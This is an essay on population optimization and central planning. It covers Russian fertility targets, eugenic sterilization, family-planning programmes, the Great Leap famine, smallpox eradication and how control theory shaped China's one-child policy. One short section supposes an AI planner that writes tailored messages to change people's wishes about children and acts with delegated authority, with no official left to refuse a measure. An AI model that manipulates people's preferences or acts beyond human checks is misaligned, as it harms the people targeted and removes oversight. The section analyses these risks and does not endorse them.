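# Optimizing Whole Populations with AI, and the History of Centrally Planned Human Welfare

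## What does it mean to optimize a population?

Optimizing a population means choosing policies to move a total or average over many people, such as births or years of healthy life, as far as possible towards a goal. Governments have tried to do this for more than a century with births, grain and disease, sometimes using explicit mathematics and often using force. Some of these programmes killed or maimed large numbers of people, and others saved millions of lives. Software now does some of the planning, and some people expect that AI systems far more capable than today's will be given such goals directly.

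Russia is one example. A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in May 2024 aimed to raise the country's total fertility rate to 1.6 by 2030 and 1.8 by 2036, according to bne IntelliNews' *Demographics and equality main national goals in Putin's latest May's Decree*. The rate was 1.41 in 2023. That November, another decree made fertility one of the measures used to evaluate regional governors, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Introduces New Performance Metrics for Regional Governors* (2024).

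In optimization terms, the fertility rate is the *objective*, the quantity an optimizer is told to raise or lower. A governor cannot set the fertility rate, but can set the size of a payment to new mothers or the rules for private abortion clinics. These are *control variables*, the quantities a planner sets to steer a system. They may have only a weak effect on the objective. Goble (2025), in *Kremlin Rating of Heads of Federal Subjects on Demographic Behavior*, reports a complaint from the Russian portal To Be Precise that the demographic indicators mostly do not depend on the governors and move too slowly for yearly grading.

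A *constraint* is a condition that a solution must satisfy even if that makes the objective worse, such as "No woman may be forced to continue a pregnancy." A *penalty* only counts against a solution, so a planner who treats coercion as a penalty will still coerce when the expected gain in births is large enough. Pertsev (2025) reports in *Putin's Irrational Demographic Policies Are Doomed to Fail* that Kremlin political managers have stifled talk of a full abortion ban because it would probably reduce the regime's popularity. That loss of popularity looks more like a penalty than a constraint, since it would no longer hold them back if popularity stopped mattering.

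The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. Statisticians take one calendar year, divide the births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, and add up the results:

TFR = f(15) + f(16) + … + f(49), where f(a) is births per woman at age a.

If women at each of thirty ages have 5 births per 100 women that year, and women at other ages have none, the rate is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. *Replacement level* is the rate at which a generation replaces itself, leaving migration aside. It is usually put at 2.1, a little above 2, because slightly more than half of babies are boys and some girls die before they can have children. Child mortality is higher in poor countries, so the figure for the whole world is nearer 2.20. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026)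 takes this figure from a recent economics paper.

No real woman lives through the imaginary lifetime in that formula, so the rate is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the planner wants (here, presumably, more Russians in the long run). Our World in Data's *Why the total fertility rate doesn't necessarily tell us the number* (2025) shows how far the proxy can diverge from the goal, using a toy population in which every woman has two children. Half the women who had planned a birth in 2023 wait a year, except those too old to wait. The rate drops from 2.0 to 1.1, rises to 2.9 the next year and returns to 2.0, although every woman still has two children.

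A baby bonus can raise the fertility rate temporarily by encouraging couples to have a child earlier whom they would have had anyway. The demographer Salavat Abylkalikov, in The Moscow Times' *Despite Costly Programs and an Intensified Family Values Campaign* (2025), says that Russia's programmes have mainly had this effect. This makes it hard to interpret Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova's announcement, in RIA Novosti's *Голикова рассказала о росте среднего коэффициента рождаемости в 11 регионах* (2026), that fertility had risen in eleven regions over the past year. Nationally, the rate fell in 2025, to 1.374 according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Urges Businesses to Encourage Employees to Have More Children* (2026), or to 1.361 according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's rural fertility rate falls to lowest level since Soviet period* (2026).

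### Totals and the people in them

Even a perfectly measured total can improve while the people it counts do badly. The Siberian republic of Tuva has one of Russia's highest fertility rates, at 2.3 children per woman. The Moscow Times reported that it also had the country's highest rate of births to girls aged 15 to 17 in 2023, at 9.5 per 1,000. A governor's scorecard counts each of those births the same as a birth to a couple who had hoped for a child for years.

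In a survey across 14 countries, the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA, 2025) found that one person in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted. One in five also said others had pressured them to have children when they did not want to. A government could raise the fertility rate either by helping people who want more children or by putting more pressure on people who do not.

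The same thing happens with a direct measure of wellbeing. Suppose a planner could score five people from 0 to 10 and had to choose between two policies.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Policy A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Policy B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |

A planner who maximizes the average picks Policy A, which leaves Person 5 far worse off. If the planner also requires that nobody end up worse off than now, Policy B wins, although its average is 0.6 points lower. Weights can also change the ranking. If Person 5 counts three times as much as each other person, Policy A scores 39 ÷ 7, or about 5.6, which is worse than doing nothing.

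Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that counting everyone equally is a value judgement like any other, though it may look neutral. They write social welfare as the average of w × u, where u is how well a person fares under a policy and w is a weight that the planner chooses, so counting everyone equally means choosing to set every w to 1.

Births are a further complication because the policy changes the number of people. If a sixth person with a score of 3 joins the "Now" row, the total rises from 30 to 33 and the average falls from 6 to 5.5, though none of the original five people has gained or lost anything. A planner has to choose whether to pursue the total or the average before any calculation can start.

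### What an AI system might do for the planner

An AI system could play four roles in the Russian ministry's work. It could *predict*, for example by estimating next year's births in each district. It could *allocate*, by ranking applicants for fertility treatment or nursery places, so that people below a cut-off go without. It could *persuade*, by writing messages tailored to each recipient and testing which ones lead people to have a child sooner. Or it could *decide with delegated authority*. The ministry would give it the target and the power to change payments and rules, and officials would review the results afterwards.

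Predicting and allocating are hard to separate. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that has money to help some of its students pass a graduation exam. The school trains a model on past participants to predict whom the aid will help, then admits the students with the best predictions, without considering how much each student would gain from passing or whether those admitted will turn up. When places are scarce, applicants also have a reason to make themselves look like good prospects. Rosenfeld and Xu argue more broadly that machine learning in social settings always allocates something scarce. A model of limited accuracy will be right about some people and wrong about others, so choosing a model also means choosing who gets correct predictions.

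Persuasion weakens one ordinary check on a birth policy, which is to ask people whether they have the families they want. If the system's job is to change what they want, a yes is weaker evidence that the policy did them good. Delegating decisions to the system removes another check, the official who might refuse to carry out a particular measure. Someone must now anticipate what that official would have refused to do and write it down as a constraint.

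### How populations became objects of policy

A state has to count its people before it can manage their number. The United States held its first census in 1790 and counted 3.9 million people. Britain followed in 1801, three years after Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. Malthus argued that population, if unchecked, grows geometrically while food supply grows only arithmetically. Hunger, disease or restraint must then hold numbers down, an argument that made population size look like a variable with right and wrong values.

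Eugenicists wanted to improve the average inherited quality of a nation by stopping people they judged unfit from reproducing. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. Sweden passed a sterilization law in 1934, widened it in 1941, and replaced it in the mid-1970s. By then, doctors had sterilized about 63,000 people, most of them women, and how many freely agreed is still disputed. Under Japan's Eugenic Protection Law, which lasted from 1948 to 1996, surgeons sterilized about 25,000 people, some 16,500 of them without consent. Japan's Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional only in 2024. These countries had elected legislatures and independent courts, which suggests that dictatorship alone doesn't explain such harm, though many of the victims were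 in institutions and had little access to the courts or political process.

Concern about population size became prominent after the Second World War. Most demographers of the 1940s had expected growth to level off by itself, as better health, schooling and city life led parents to want smaller families. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of two histories of family planning, demographers changed their minds around 1950 and began to treat lower birth rates as a precondition of development. World population growth peaked in the mid-1960s at about 2 percent a year. President Lyndon Johnson said in those years that five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred spent on development. By the early 1970s, Bangladesh was spending a third of its health budget on family planning.

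This population control movement measured its success by the number of contraceptive users, so programmes favoured devices that required little effort from the user, such as intrauterine devices (IUDs), and did little to treat or even record the injuries that followed. After American patients sued the maker of one defective IUD, the Dalkon Shield, the US aid agency USAID bought thousands at a discount for use abroad. Clinics fitted the device in nearly half a million women in forty-two developing countries before its recall in 1975. The most coercive programmes were India's sterilization campaign of the mid-1970s and China's one-child policy.

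### The dispute over family planning

The historian Matthew Connelly told this story in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), and it angered many people who work in family planning. Connelly supports women's right to control their own fertility but objects to the goal of lowering birth rates. In *Can We Talk About Overpopulation?* (Craig, 2009), Connelly says that programmes with that aim are bound to commit abuses. Even where Western planners tried to act ethically, medical workers in several South Asian countries coerced patients into sterilization because the workers thought lower birth rates would help their own careers.

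The critics mostly accept these facts but think they are given too much weight. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, most programmes were not coercive, and Connelly dwells too long on those that were. The review describes family planning as one of the great successes of public health, because contraception gives women more independence and longer gaps between pregnancies, which lead to healthier children and fewer deaths in childbirth. The critics' favourite example is Thailand. Craig recounts that a programme there offered the pill to all poor women from the 1960s, and that the number of children per woman fell from six to three in less than twenty years. Thailand's government had openly adopted slower population growth as a national aim in 1970, so "bound to" seems too strong.

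Connelly argues that the programmes have been given too much credit for the fall in birth rates. The otherwise critical review gives this some support, since birth rates fell about as fast in countries with limited programmes as in those with very aggressive ones. If that is right, the coercion achieved little, and the Thai programme may also have achieved less than the drop from six to three suggests.

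A programme can also fail its clients without forcing anyone. In her book on Haiti, the anthropologist Catherine Maternowska studies a USAID-supported clinic that opened in 1983 in Cité Soleil, a slum of Port-au-Prince. The funders measured success in prescriptions filled and people sterilized. Staff pushed long-acting hormonal methods and dismissed complaints about bleeding and dizziness. They understood little about why women there wanted children. Often, a child was a woman's only claim on a man's income. By the early 1990s, about 10 percent of residents regularly used contraception, and the birth rate had risen slightly. An earlier Haitian project that combined family planning with pig farming and small loans had reached 40 percent of couples. The comparison is rough because the projects ran decades apart, but it suggests that the clinic's narrow objective hurt its results even by its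 own measure.

At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, a broad coalition of health experts and women's rights advocates committed to ending programmes with numerical targets. But in 2008 the economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that squeamishness about population was leaving some 200 million women without birth control, and he wanted to limit the world's population to 8 billion by 2050. It had reached 8.2 billion by 2024 (United Nations, 2024). Lynn Freedman, a public health professor at Columbia, replied to Sachs that aid agencies set performance targets out of habit, and that officials can easily misuse them to violate people's rights.

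### The turn to raising births

Since then the worry has shifted from too many births to too few. World fertility has fallen from almost 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?*. UNFPA counted 19 governments trying to raise birth rates in 1986 and 55 in 2015. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility is now probably below replacement. Aris reports that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some thirty years earlier than the United Nations projects. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they find that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern of decline, which leaves a planner unsure what to change to reverse it. Singapore has committed almost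 S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87.

Some governments that once worked to prevent births now encourage them. China's cabinet called in October 2026 for more support to families to stabilise the number of births, according to Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026). In November, Kaiser's *'Have three or more children'* (2026) reported that the health minister of the Indian state of Chhattisgarh had urged people to have three or more children. UNFPA, which supported China's family planning association in the 1980s while coercion was official policy there, now warns governments against fertility targets, whether to raise or lower births.

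## Why did large schemes to improve human life fail, and why did some succeed?

Population programmes were part of a larger twentieth-century effort to improve human life by central planning, which also included farming, housing and public health. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the best-known explanation of the failures. In it, the political scientist James C. Scott asks why so many well-intentioned schemes went badly wrong.

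Scott starts with how little early states knew about their subjects. A king could not tell how many people lived in a district, what they owned or what tax they could bear. Scott uses *legibility* to mean making people and places simple and uniform enough for an administration to count and direct. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers served this purpose. They also changed what they recorded. A land register, for example, had the force of law, so villagers who held a field by custom could lose their rights to it if the register had no column for customary rights.

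Scott argues that a full-scale disaster requires four conditions. The first is legibility, which he does not consider harmful in itself, since a welfare state needs it as much as a despot does. The second is *high modernism*, the confidence that planners can redesign society from above by scientific means. The third is an authoritarian state willing to force the design on people. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist, as often happens after a war or revolution.

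These conditions explain how a bad plan gets carried out. To explain why the plan is bad, Scott turns to *local knowledge*, the practical knowledge of particular circumstances that people hold and find hard to write down. (Scott calls it *mētis*, a Greek word.) In a Malaysian village where Scott did fieldwork, red ants were destroying the fruit of a prized mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, knew that a smaller black ant fought the red ones and would lay its eggs inside the curled dead leaves of a nipah palm. Mat Isa put out leaves, waited some weeks for the eggs, and then laid the leaves against the tree. The black ants defeated the red ones, and the fruit survived. Scott doubts any agricultural official would have known this or thought to ask, but adds that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one.

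### The German forest

Scott's model case is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there feared a shortage of wood and wanted a steady income from state forests, so they needed to know how much timber they had. In Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's method, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and tagged every tree with a nail in one of five colours, according to its size. An assistant who set out with 200 nails of one colour and came back with 60 had counted 140 trees of that size. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. Foresters multiplied the counts by these volumes to get the timber in the plot, then scaled that up to the whole forest.

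After simplifying their picture of the forest, they changed the forest to match it. They cleared the underbrush, cut down the mixed old trees and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees the same age. Real trees now resembled the standard tree in the tables, and a crew with little training could manage them by following written rules.

This was a great success for the first crop, which could take eighty years to mature. The new forests produced more wood and money, and foresters around the world copied them. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had taken from the old forest, but the foresters did not count these in their tables.

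Timber production began to fall with the second planting. A forestry expert quoted by Scott estimated the loss at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first trees had apparently drawn on rich soil that the mixed forest had built up, and with the underbrush and dead wood gone, little replaced the nutrients. Pests that specialize in spruce multiplied, and storms did more damage to stands of a single age. Foresters tried to repair the system by putting up nesting boxes in place of hollow trees and bringing in ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended. The people who designed the new forests were long dead by the time the problem showed clearly, which took about a century.

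### Tanzania's planned villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted farmers to live in villages because the state could not bring schools, clinics and clean water to homesteads scattered across the country. At first, he insisted that nobody should be forced to move. Most farmers stayed where they were, and in December 1973 he made living in villages compulsory.

Scott says the campaign had moved at least 5 million people by 1976. Askew's *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (2008) gives about 10 million for the longer period from 1967 to 1977. Nyerere reported that 13 million people were living in 7,684 villages, but in some regions officials had relabelled existing settlements as villages.

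In a trial run in Tanzania's Dodoma region in 1970, planning teams had one day to plan each village, and the national campaign gave them even less time. They preferred sites along main roads, which officials could easily reach. About 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent farming. Many farmers now lived too far from their fields to protect the crops from pests, and the country had to import huge amounts of food. Officials burned houses to stop people from going back. Regional leaders competed over how many people they had moved, and a few truckloads of angry families left at a staked-out site counted as a village.

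Scott argues that haste and force made things worse, but that even a patient, gentle campaign would have failed because no administration could have learned enough about how each group of farmers lived. The claim is hard to test, partly because the ruling party shut down the most promising alternative. Starting in 1960, young party activists in the south set up fifteen communal villages on their own initiative, and Nyerere held one of them up as a model. When officials ordered each family there to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested. In 1968 the government banned their association and seized its property.

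The policy did help unite a new country. *State-Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2022) compared Tanzanians by where they lived and how old they were at the time. Those whom the policy had affected most were more likely to marry across ethnic lines and, decades later, had a stronger sense of national identity. Carlitz and colleagues think the main cause was what children learned in school. But the policy also weakened people's demand for democratic accountability, which is one way to find out that such a scheme is failing.

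### The Great Leap famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, depending on the estimate, which makes it the deadliest in history. By then the state had taken over farming completely and banned private stores of grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not leave to look for food elsewhere. Each autumn the government took grain from the countryside to feed the cities, to export and to keep in reserve.

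Most earlier explanations of China's Great Famine combined a poor harvest with heavy government procurement. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) use records from 19 provinces to show that these two causes cannot fully explain the famine. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. The researchers estimate that 804 calories would have been enough to prevent mass death and 1,871 enough to support heavy labour. There was enough food on average, so some places must have had far less than others.

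They then found that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, which was not the case in normal years. Because officials had exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive for rapid industrialization, the researchers estimated each harvest from weather, land and population, using the relationship between these and output in other years. They also checked the 1990 census and found that counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors from the years around the famine.

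Their explanation is that the government set each region's quota in advance, from harvests that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from more productive regions. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain. In one year out of five, every harvest falls by 20 percent. Region A harvests 250 tons in a normal year and 200 in a bad one, so its average harvest is 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 200 = 240 tons. The planner sets fixed quotas that would give all three places an equal share of the average total harvest.

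| Tons of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Average expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, Region A, the best farming region, starves because its harvest falls by more tons than Region B's while its quota stays the same. The country has 336 tons and needs only 300, so a planner who waited for the harvest and divided it equally could have given each place 112 tons.

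To see how much this mattered in practice, Meng and colleagues estimated the gap between the harvest the government would have expected and the actual harvest in each province from 1954 to 1964. Death rates rose where the harvest fell well short of expectations. They calculate that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. This rough figure does not separate the effects of taking too much grain and sending relief too late. It also leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, such as the political zeal of provincial leaders.

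The missing knowledge here was much simpler than Mat Isa's. People in every village could see that their grain was running out, but that information had to reach the country's leaders, and they had to act on it. Fixed quotas made some sense because local officials sometimes hid grain or exaggerated the harvest, and a quota set in advance gave them less reason to lie. But the central government often needed more than a year to establish how much a region had grown, and a political purge in 1957 had removed many of its statisticians. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of trouble in July 1959, the other leaders did not cut procurement. They began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died.

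After the famine, the government mostly kept its quota system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. China had other bad harvests, though none as bad as 1959's, but no more famines. The smaller quotas left villages with more food to fall back on when planners made mistakes.

### Planned programmes that saved lives

The same Chinese state had already greatly improved public health. Meng and colleagues note that infectious disease killed relatively few people during the famine, unlike in most famines, partly because of earlier government health measures and the use of the insecticide DDT.

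London's sewers are an older example of successful planning. After the stink of the Thames became unbearable in the summer of 1858, Parliament let the city's public works board borrow the money to build the sewers, and London ratepayers paid it back. The city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, killed more than 5,000 people, most of them in the East End, where the new system was not yet working. The statistician William Farr used the official death returns to trace the outbreak to a single water company. He could not have done this without the kind of record-keeping that Scott calls legibility.

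The greatest success was against smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1959, the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate the disease. It stepped up the campaign in 1967, when smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people a year. In October 1977, Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, became the last person to catch it naturally.

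The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for that, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This stopped the outbreaks. Elsewhere, smallpox had survived in places that reached the 80 percent target. The WHO made finding and surrounding cases central to its strategy, and judged progress more by the number of cases than by the number of vaccinations.

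The smallpox campaign got fast feedback because the rash usually appears within about two weeks of infection and most people can recognize it. When workers in India began searching from house to house in 1973, they found far more cases than officials had reported, and the campaign later paid rewards to people who reported new ones. The goal also had an end point. Governments could stop vaccinating once there were no more cases, whereas a ministry ordered to raise grain deliveries can always ask for more.

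People who share a goal may still not consent to the means of reaching it. Almost everyone wanted to be rid of smallpox, but the historian Paul Greenough has documented how some vaccination teams in India and Bangladesh broke into homes and vaccinated people by force in the last years of the eradication campaign. The campaign succeeded despite this coercion.

Smallpox eradication succeeded partly because of good management, but smallpox was also an easier target than malaria. It infects only humans, is easy to recognize, and has a vaccine that protects for years after a single dose. People wanted malaria gone just as much, and the WHO ran a campaign against it from 1955 to 1969, mainly by spraying houses with DDT according to a standard procedure. The spraying helped rid several countries of malaria, but elsewhere mosquitoes became resistant and funding ran out. Sri Lanka recorded 17 malaria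 cases in 1963 and more than half a million in 1969.

Vaccination has also succeeded against diseases other than smallpox. A study led by the WHO estimated in 2024 that vaccination programmes had saved 154 million lives over the previous fifty years, mostly those of young children. These programmes depend on national targets, standard schedules and central records, but also on local health workers who know which families have missed a dose and why.

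### Is planning the real culprit?

Scott credits public health programmes, social security and equality before the law partly to high-modernist simplification, and says that he is not making a blanket case against planning. Readers often take him, however, to have shown that large plans cannot work. Raghavan and Schneier, in *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, write that the attempt to run societies through rigid systems "was always doomed to fail" and present this as Scott's view. The blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads him more fairly. It says that Scott opposes authoritarian power more than science and wants planners to let the people affected help with the design.

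A more serious problem is how Scott chose the cases. The book is mainly about failures, so it can show that the four conditions were present in several disasters but not how often similar schemes turn out well. Scott drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge US government project to develop a poor region, but cut it because the book was too long. It would have been a useful comparison because it was a high-modernist project in a democracy. The claim that all four conditions are necessary also looks doubtful. Scott calls Tanzania's state relatively benign and weak, and elected governments in Sweden and the United States sterilized tens of thousands of people. Scott could reply that these were not full-scale disasters, but then the claim depends heavily on what counts as one.

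Other critics think Scott blames the wrong thing. *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets* compares the four conditions to a list of wildfire causes that includes dry brush, strong winds and a committed arsonist. On this view, authoritarianism is the arsonist and should have been the book's main subject. The famine strongly supports this argument. China's leaders ignored a warning, and nobody could vote them out or print the story. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine.

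But unchecked power does not explain why spruce grew badly in its second generation, or why the WHO, which could not give orders to any government, failed against malaria. Planners can be wrong under any political system, but their mistakes are more likely to stay small where people can object and officials have to listen. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) places Scott's book in the tradition of Austrian economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who had long argued against central planning. Scott rejects their free-market conclusion because large companies also simplify the world to suit themselves.

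The political scientist Henry Farrell, who admires Scott, makes a different objection in *High Modernism made our world*, written just after Scott's death in 2024. He argues that people could not live what they now consider acceptable lives without large bureaucracies and markets, and that almost nobody, including most peasants, wants to go back to a society that runs on peasant knowledge. Farrell thinks Scott is much better at explaining what goes wrong than at saying what to do instead. Scott valued democracy, both as a check on officials and as a source of information, but never worked out how to combine it with the large systems that modern life needs. Farrell quotes the economist Suresh Naidu, whose answer is to build high modernism "better and different".

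## What happened when China treated births as a control problem?

From 1980 to 2015, China's one-child policy limited most couples to a single child. The scientists who argued for it had differential equations and some of the country's few computers, whereas German foresters had planned with tables of standard trees and Tanzania's village planners with whatever they could see in a day. The policy's leading scientific advocate, Song Jian, was an expert in missile guidance. He applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, to China's population.

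The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has done more than anyone to reconstruct how this happened. Few demographers had Song's connections. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010) describes him as a former soldier who had trained in the Soviet Union and a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser.

### A conversation in Twente

In the spring of 1975, a Chinese delegation turned up unannounced at Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands. The professor who should have received them was away, so a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, spent the day with Song. Olsder recalls in Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* that they ran out of conversation and went for a beer. Olsder then described his group's study of an imaginary island that nobody could enter or leave, which immediately interested Song.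 The group was studying, for example, how to correct the balance if the island had too many old people.

The Dutch group had taken up the subject because of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a foundation concerned about the world's future. Its computer model suggested that the world economy was heading for catastrophe as resources ran out and pollution grew. In 1978, Song went to a congress of control engineers in Helsinki, where he met Olsder again and noticed that other Europeans were applying control theory to population. Back in China, he set up a small team to do the same with Chinese data, as Bacaër (2011) recounts in *China's one-child policy (1980)*. Olsder did not learn what had come of the conversation until 2008, when a Dutch journalist called him about Greenhalgh's book.

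### The population equation

Song's team used an equation that mathematicians had known since the 1920s. Let P(x, t) be the number of people aged x at time t, and m(x) the death rate at that age. Then

∂P/∂t + ∂P/∂x = −m(x)P.

The left-hand side of the equation follows people as they age, and the right-hand side subtracts those who die. A computer can work through it a year at a time, counting next year's 31-year-olds as this year's 30-year-olds minus those who die in between.

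Babies enter at age zero:

P(0, t) = b(t) × f × ∫ h(x)P(x, t) dx.

Here f is the share of births that are girls, about 0.487, and h(x) describes how births are spread over mothers' ages. The control variable is b(t), the total fertility rate. For example, if a country had 20 million 25-year-olds, about 9.7 million of them would be women. If all women gave birth at 25, these women would have 22.4 million babies at a fertility rate of 2.3 and 9.7 million at a rate of 1.

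The same equations give a replacement level of 1 ÷ 0.487, or about 2.05 births per woman, if early deaths are ignored. Counting those deaths, the team put it at 2.19 for China.

### How fast can a population shrink?

Olsder and a colleague, R.C.W. Strijbos, worked on the island problem and wrote it up as a university memorandum in 1975. In the published version, *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, they ask how to bring a population down to a chosen size as quickly as possible. Their control variable is the number of births, which they call u(t).

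With no other conditions, the answer is to cut births at once to the number that the smaller population will need, then wait one lifespan for everyone born earlier to die. But for decades a few workers would have to support many old people, so Olsder and Strijbos require that workers always make up at least a given fraction of the population.

Their first example, which they admit is not very realistic, shows how the constraint works. Everyone dies at the same age and works from birth until halfway through life. Workers must make up at least a third of the population. The problem is to find how far the government can shrink the population in two lifespans if births must stay constant throughout the second.

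If Y is the number of people in the younger half of the lifespan and O is the number in the older half, the constraint is Y ≥ (Y + O)/3, which simplifies to Y ≥ O/2. After half a lifespan, everyone who was young has become old, and everyone now young was born in the meantime. So the births in each half-lifespan must be at least half the births in the one before. If the birth rate starts at 1, it can fall to 1/2, then to 1/4, then to 1/8, after which it has to stay constant.

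The table shows the result for a country of 80 million people who all live to 80, with a million births a year before the programme starts.

| Year | Births per year from then on | Workers (millions) | Older half (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 40 | 250,000 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 125,000 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 120 | 125,000 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 160 | 125,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

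From year 40 to year 120, workers make up exactly a third of the population, so births could not have fallen any faster. If the government had cut births to 125,000 immediately, only one person in nine would have been working by year 40. Other schedules reach the same end, but this is the only one in which births never rise. More realistic versions need a computer. Their objective and constraints are all linear, so it can solve them by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of limits.

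Olsder and Strijbos remark that the method works equally well for making a population grow, and that they are not concerned with the social and political problems of carrying out such a programme. In practice, those problems determine whether the calculation is useful, because no government can set b or u directly. It can make rules and punish people who break them, and couples respond to those rules and punishments.

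The equations have no term for consent, so a schedule that depends on forced abortions looks the same as one every couple freely accepted. They also have no term for families who hide a birth, or who postpone one and catch up later. A preference for sons would change f, the share of girls among births, which Song's team held fixed. Dessalles and Chou (2022), in *Population dynamics and control with imposed interbirth refractory periods*, put this share at about 0.45 in China under the policy. That is roughly 122 boys for every 100 girls, compared with 105 at Song's figure. With fewer future mothers in each generation, replacement level in Song's formula rises from 2.19 to about 2.37.

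### Song's projections and the decision of 1980

Song's team took death rates, mothers' ages and the age structure of the population from sample surveys. They then chose a fertility rate and used a computer to project the population over a hundred years with that rate held constant. Bacaër gives the results.

| Children per woman | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (the team's figure for 1975) | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
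| 2.3 (the team's figure for 1978) | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

China had about 980 million people in 1980. Even at 2.0 children per woman, which is below replacement, the population would have grown by more than half, because so many people were young and had yet to have children. A policymaker who looked only at the fertility rate could easily have missed this growth.

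The projections could not show how many people China ought to have. On that question, the team claimed that the country's optimal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that only a fertility rate close to one child per woman would achieve it. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) calls these claims pseudo-science because they relied on ideas from *The Limits to Growth* that critics in the West have since largely discredited.

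The inputs were also weak. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data at the time. The team used a fertility rate of 2.3 for 1978, well below the 2.7 to 2.8 that Whyte and colleagues give for the end of the decade. The most frightening projection, 4.26 billion people, was based on women continuing to have three children each for a century, although the rate had fallen from close to six in 1970.

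Li Guangyuan, the team's computer expert, presented the results at a symposium in Chengdu in December 1979. In January 1980, the team published them in an economics journal and called for a one-child policy. The team also sent the article to Qian, who recommended it to the head of the birth planning administration. In February, China's leaders set a target of no more than 1.2 billion people in 2000. The *People's Daily* printed the projections in March. In April, a commission of politicians and specialists concluded that a one-child policy was necessary to reach the income per person that Deng Xiaoping, China's leader after Mao, wanted by 2000. The policy became official in September.

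Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, argued in the key meetings that many rural families would find it unthinkable to have only one child. Some participants favoured a voluntary policy or a limit of two children. The leaders also knew that a one-child rule might leave the country short of workers, soldiers and people to care for the old. They treated these concerns as secondary to economic growth.

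China had about 1.264 billion people in 2000, some 64 million over the target. Income per person rose anyway, from roughly $200 to $1,000.

### The campaign before the one-child policy

By 1980 the government had been forcing down births for a decade. Mao had complained in 1957 that factories had plans for producing cloth, tables and steel, but nobody had a plan for producing humans. He later wavered on the subject. In 1971 the government set a goal of cutting annual population growth from 2.5 percent to 1 percent in cities and 1.5 percent in the countryside by 1975.

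The campaign's slogan was "later, longer, fewer". Urban women had to wait until 25 to marry and rural women until 23, with higher ages for men. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and stop at two children in the city or three in the country. Birth planning workers in every village and workplace kept records of each woman's births, contraception and periods to detect unauthorized pregnancies early. Some factories had birth quotas as well as production quotas. Women who became pregnant without permission faced relentless pressure to have an abortion. If they refused, officials threatened to deny the child household registration, which families needed for ration coupons and school.

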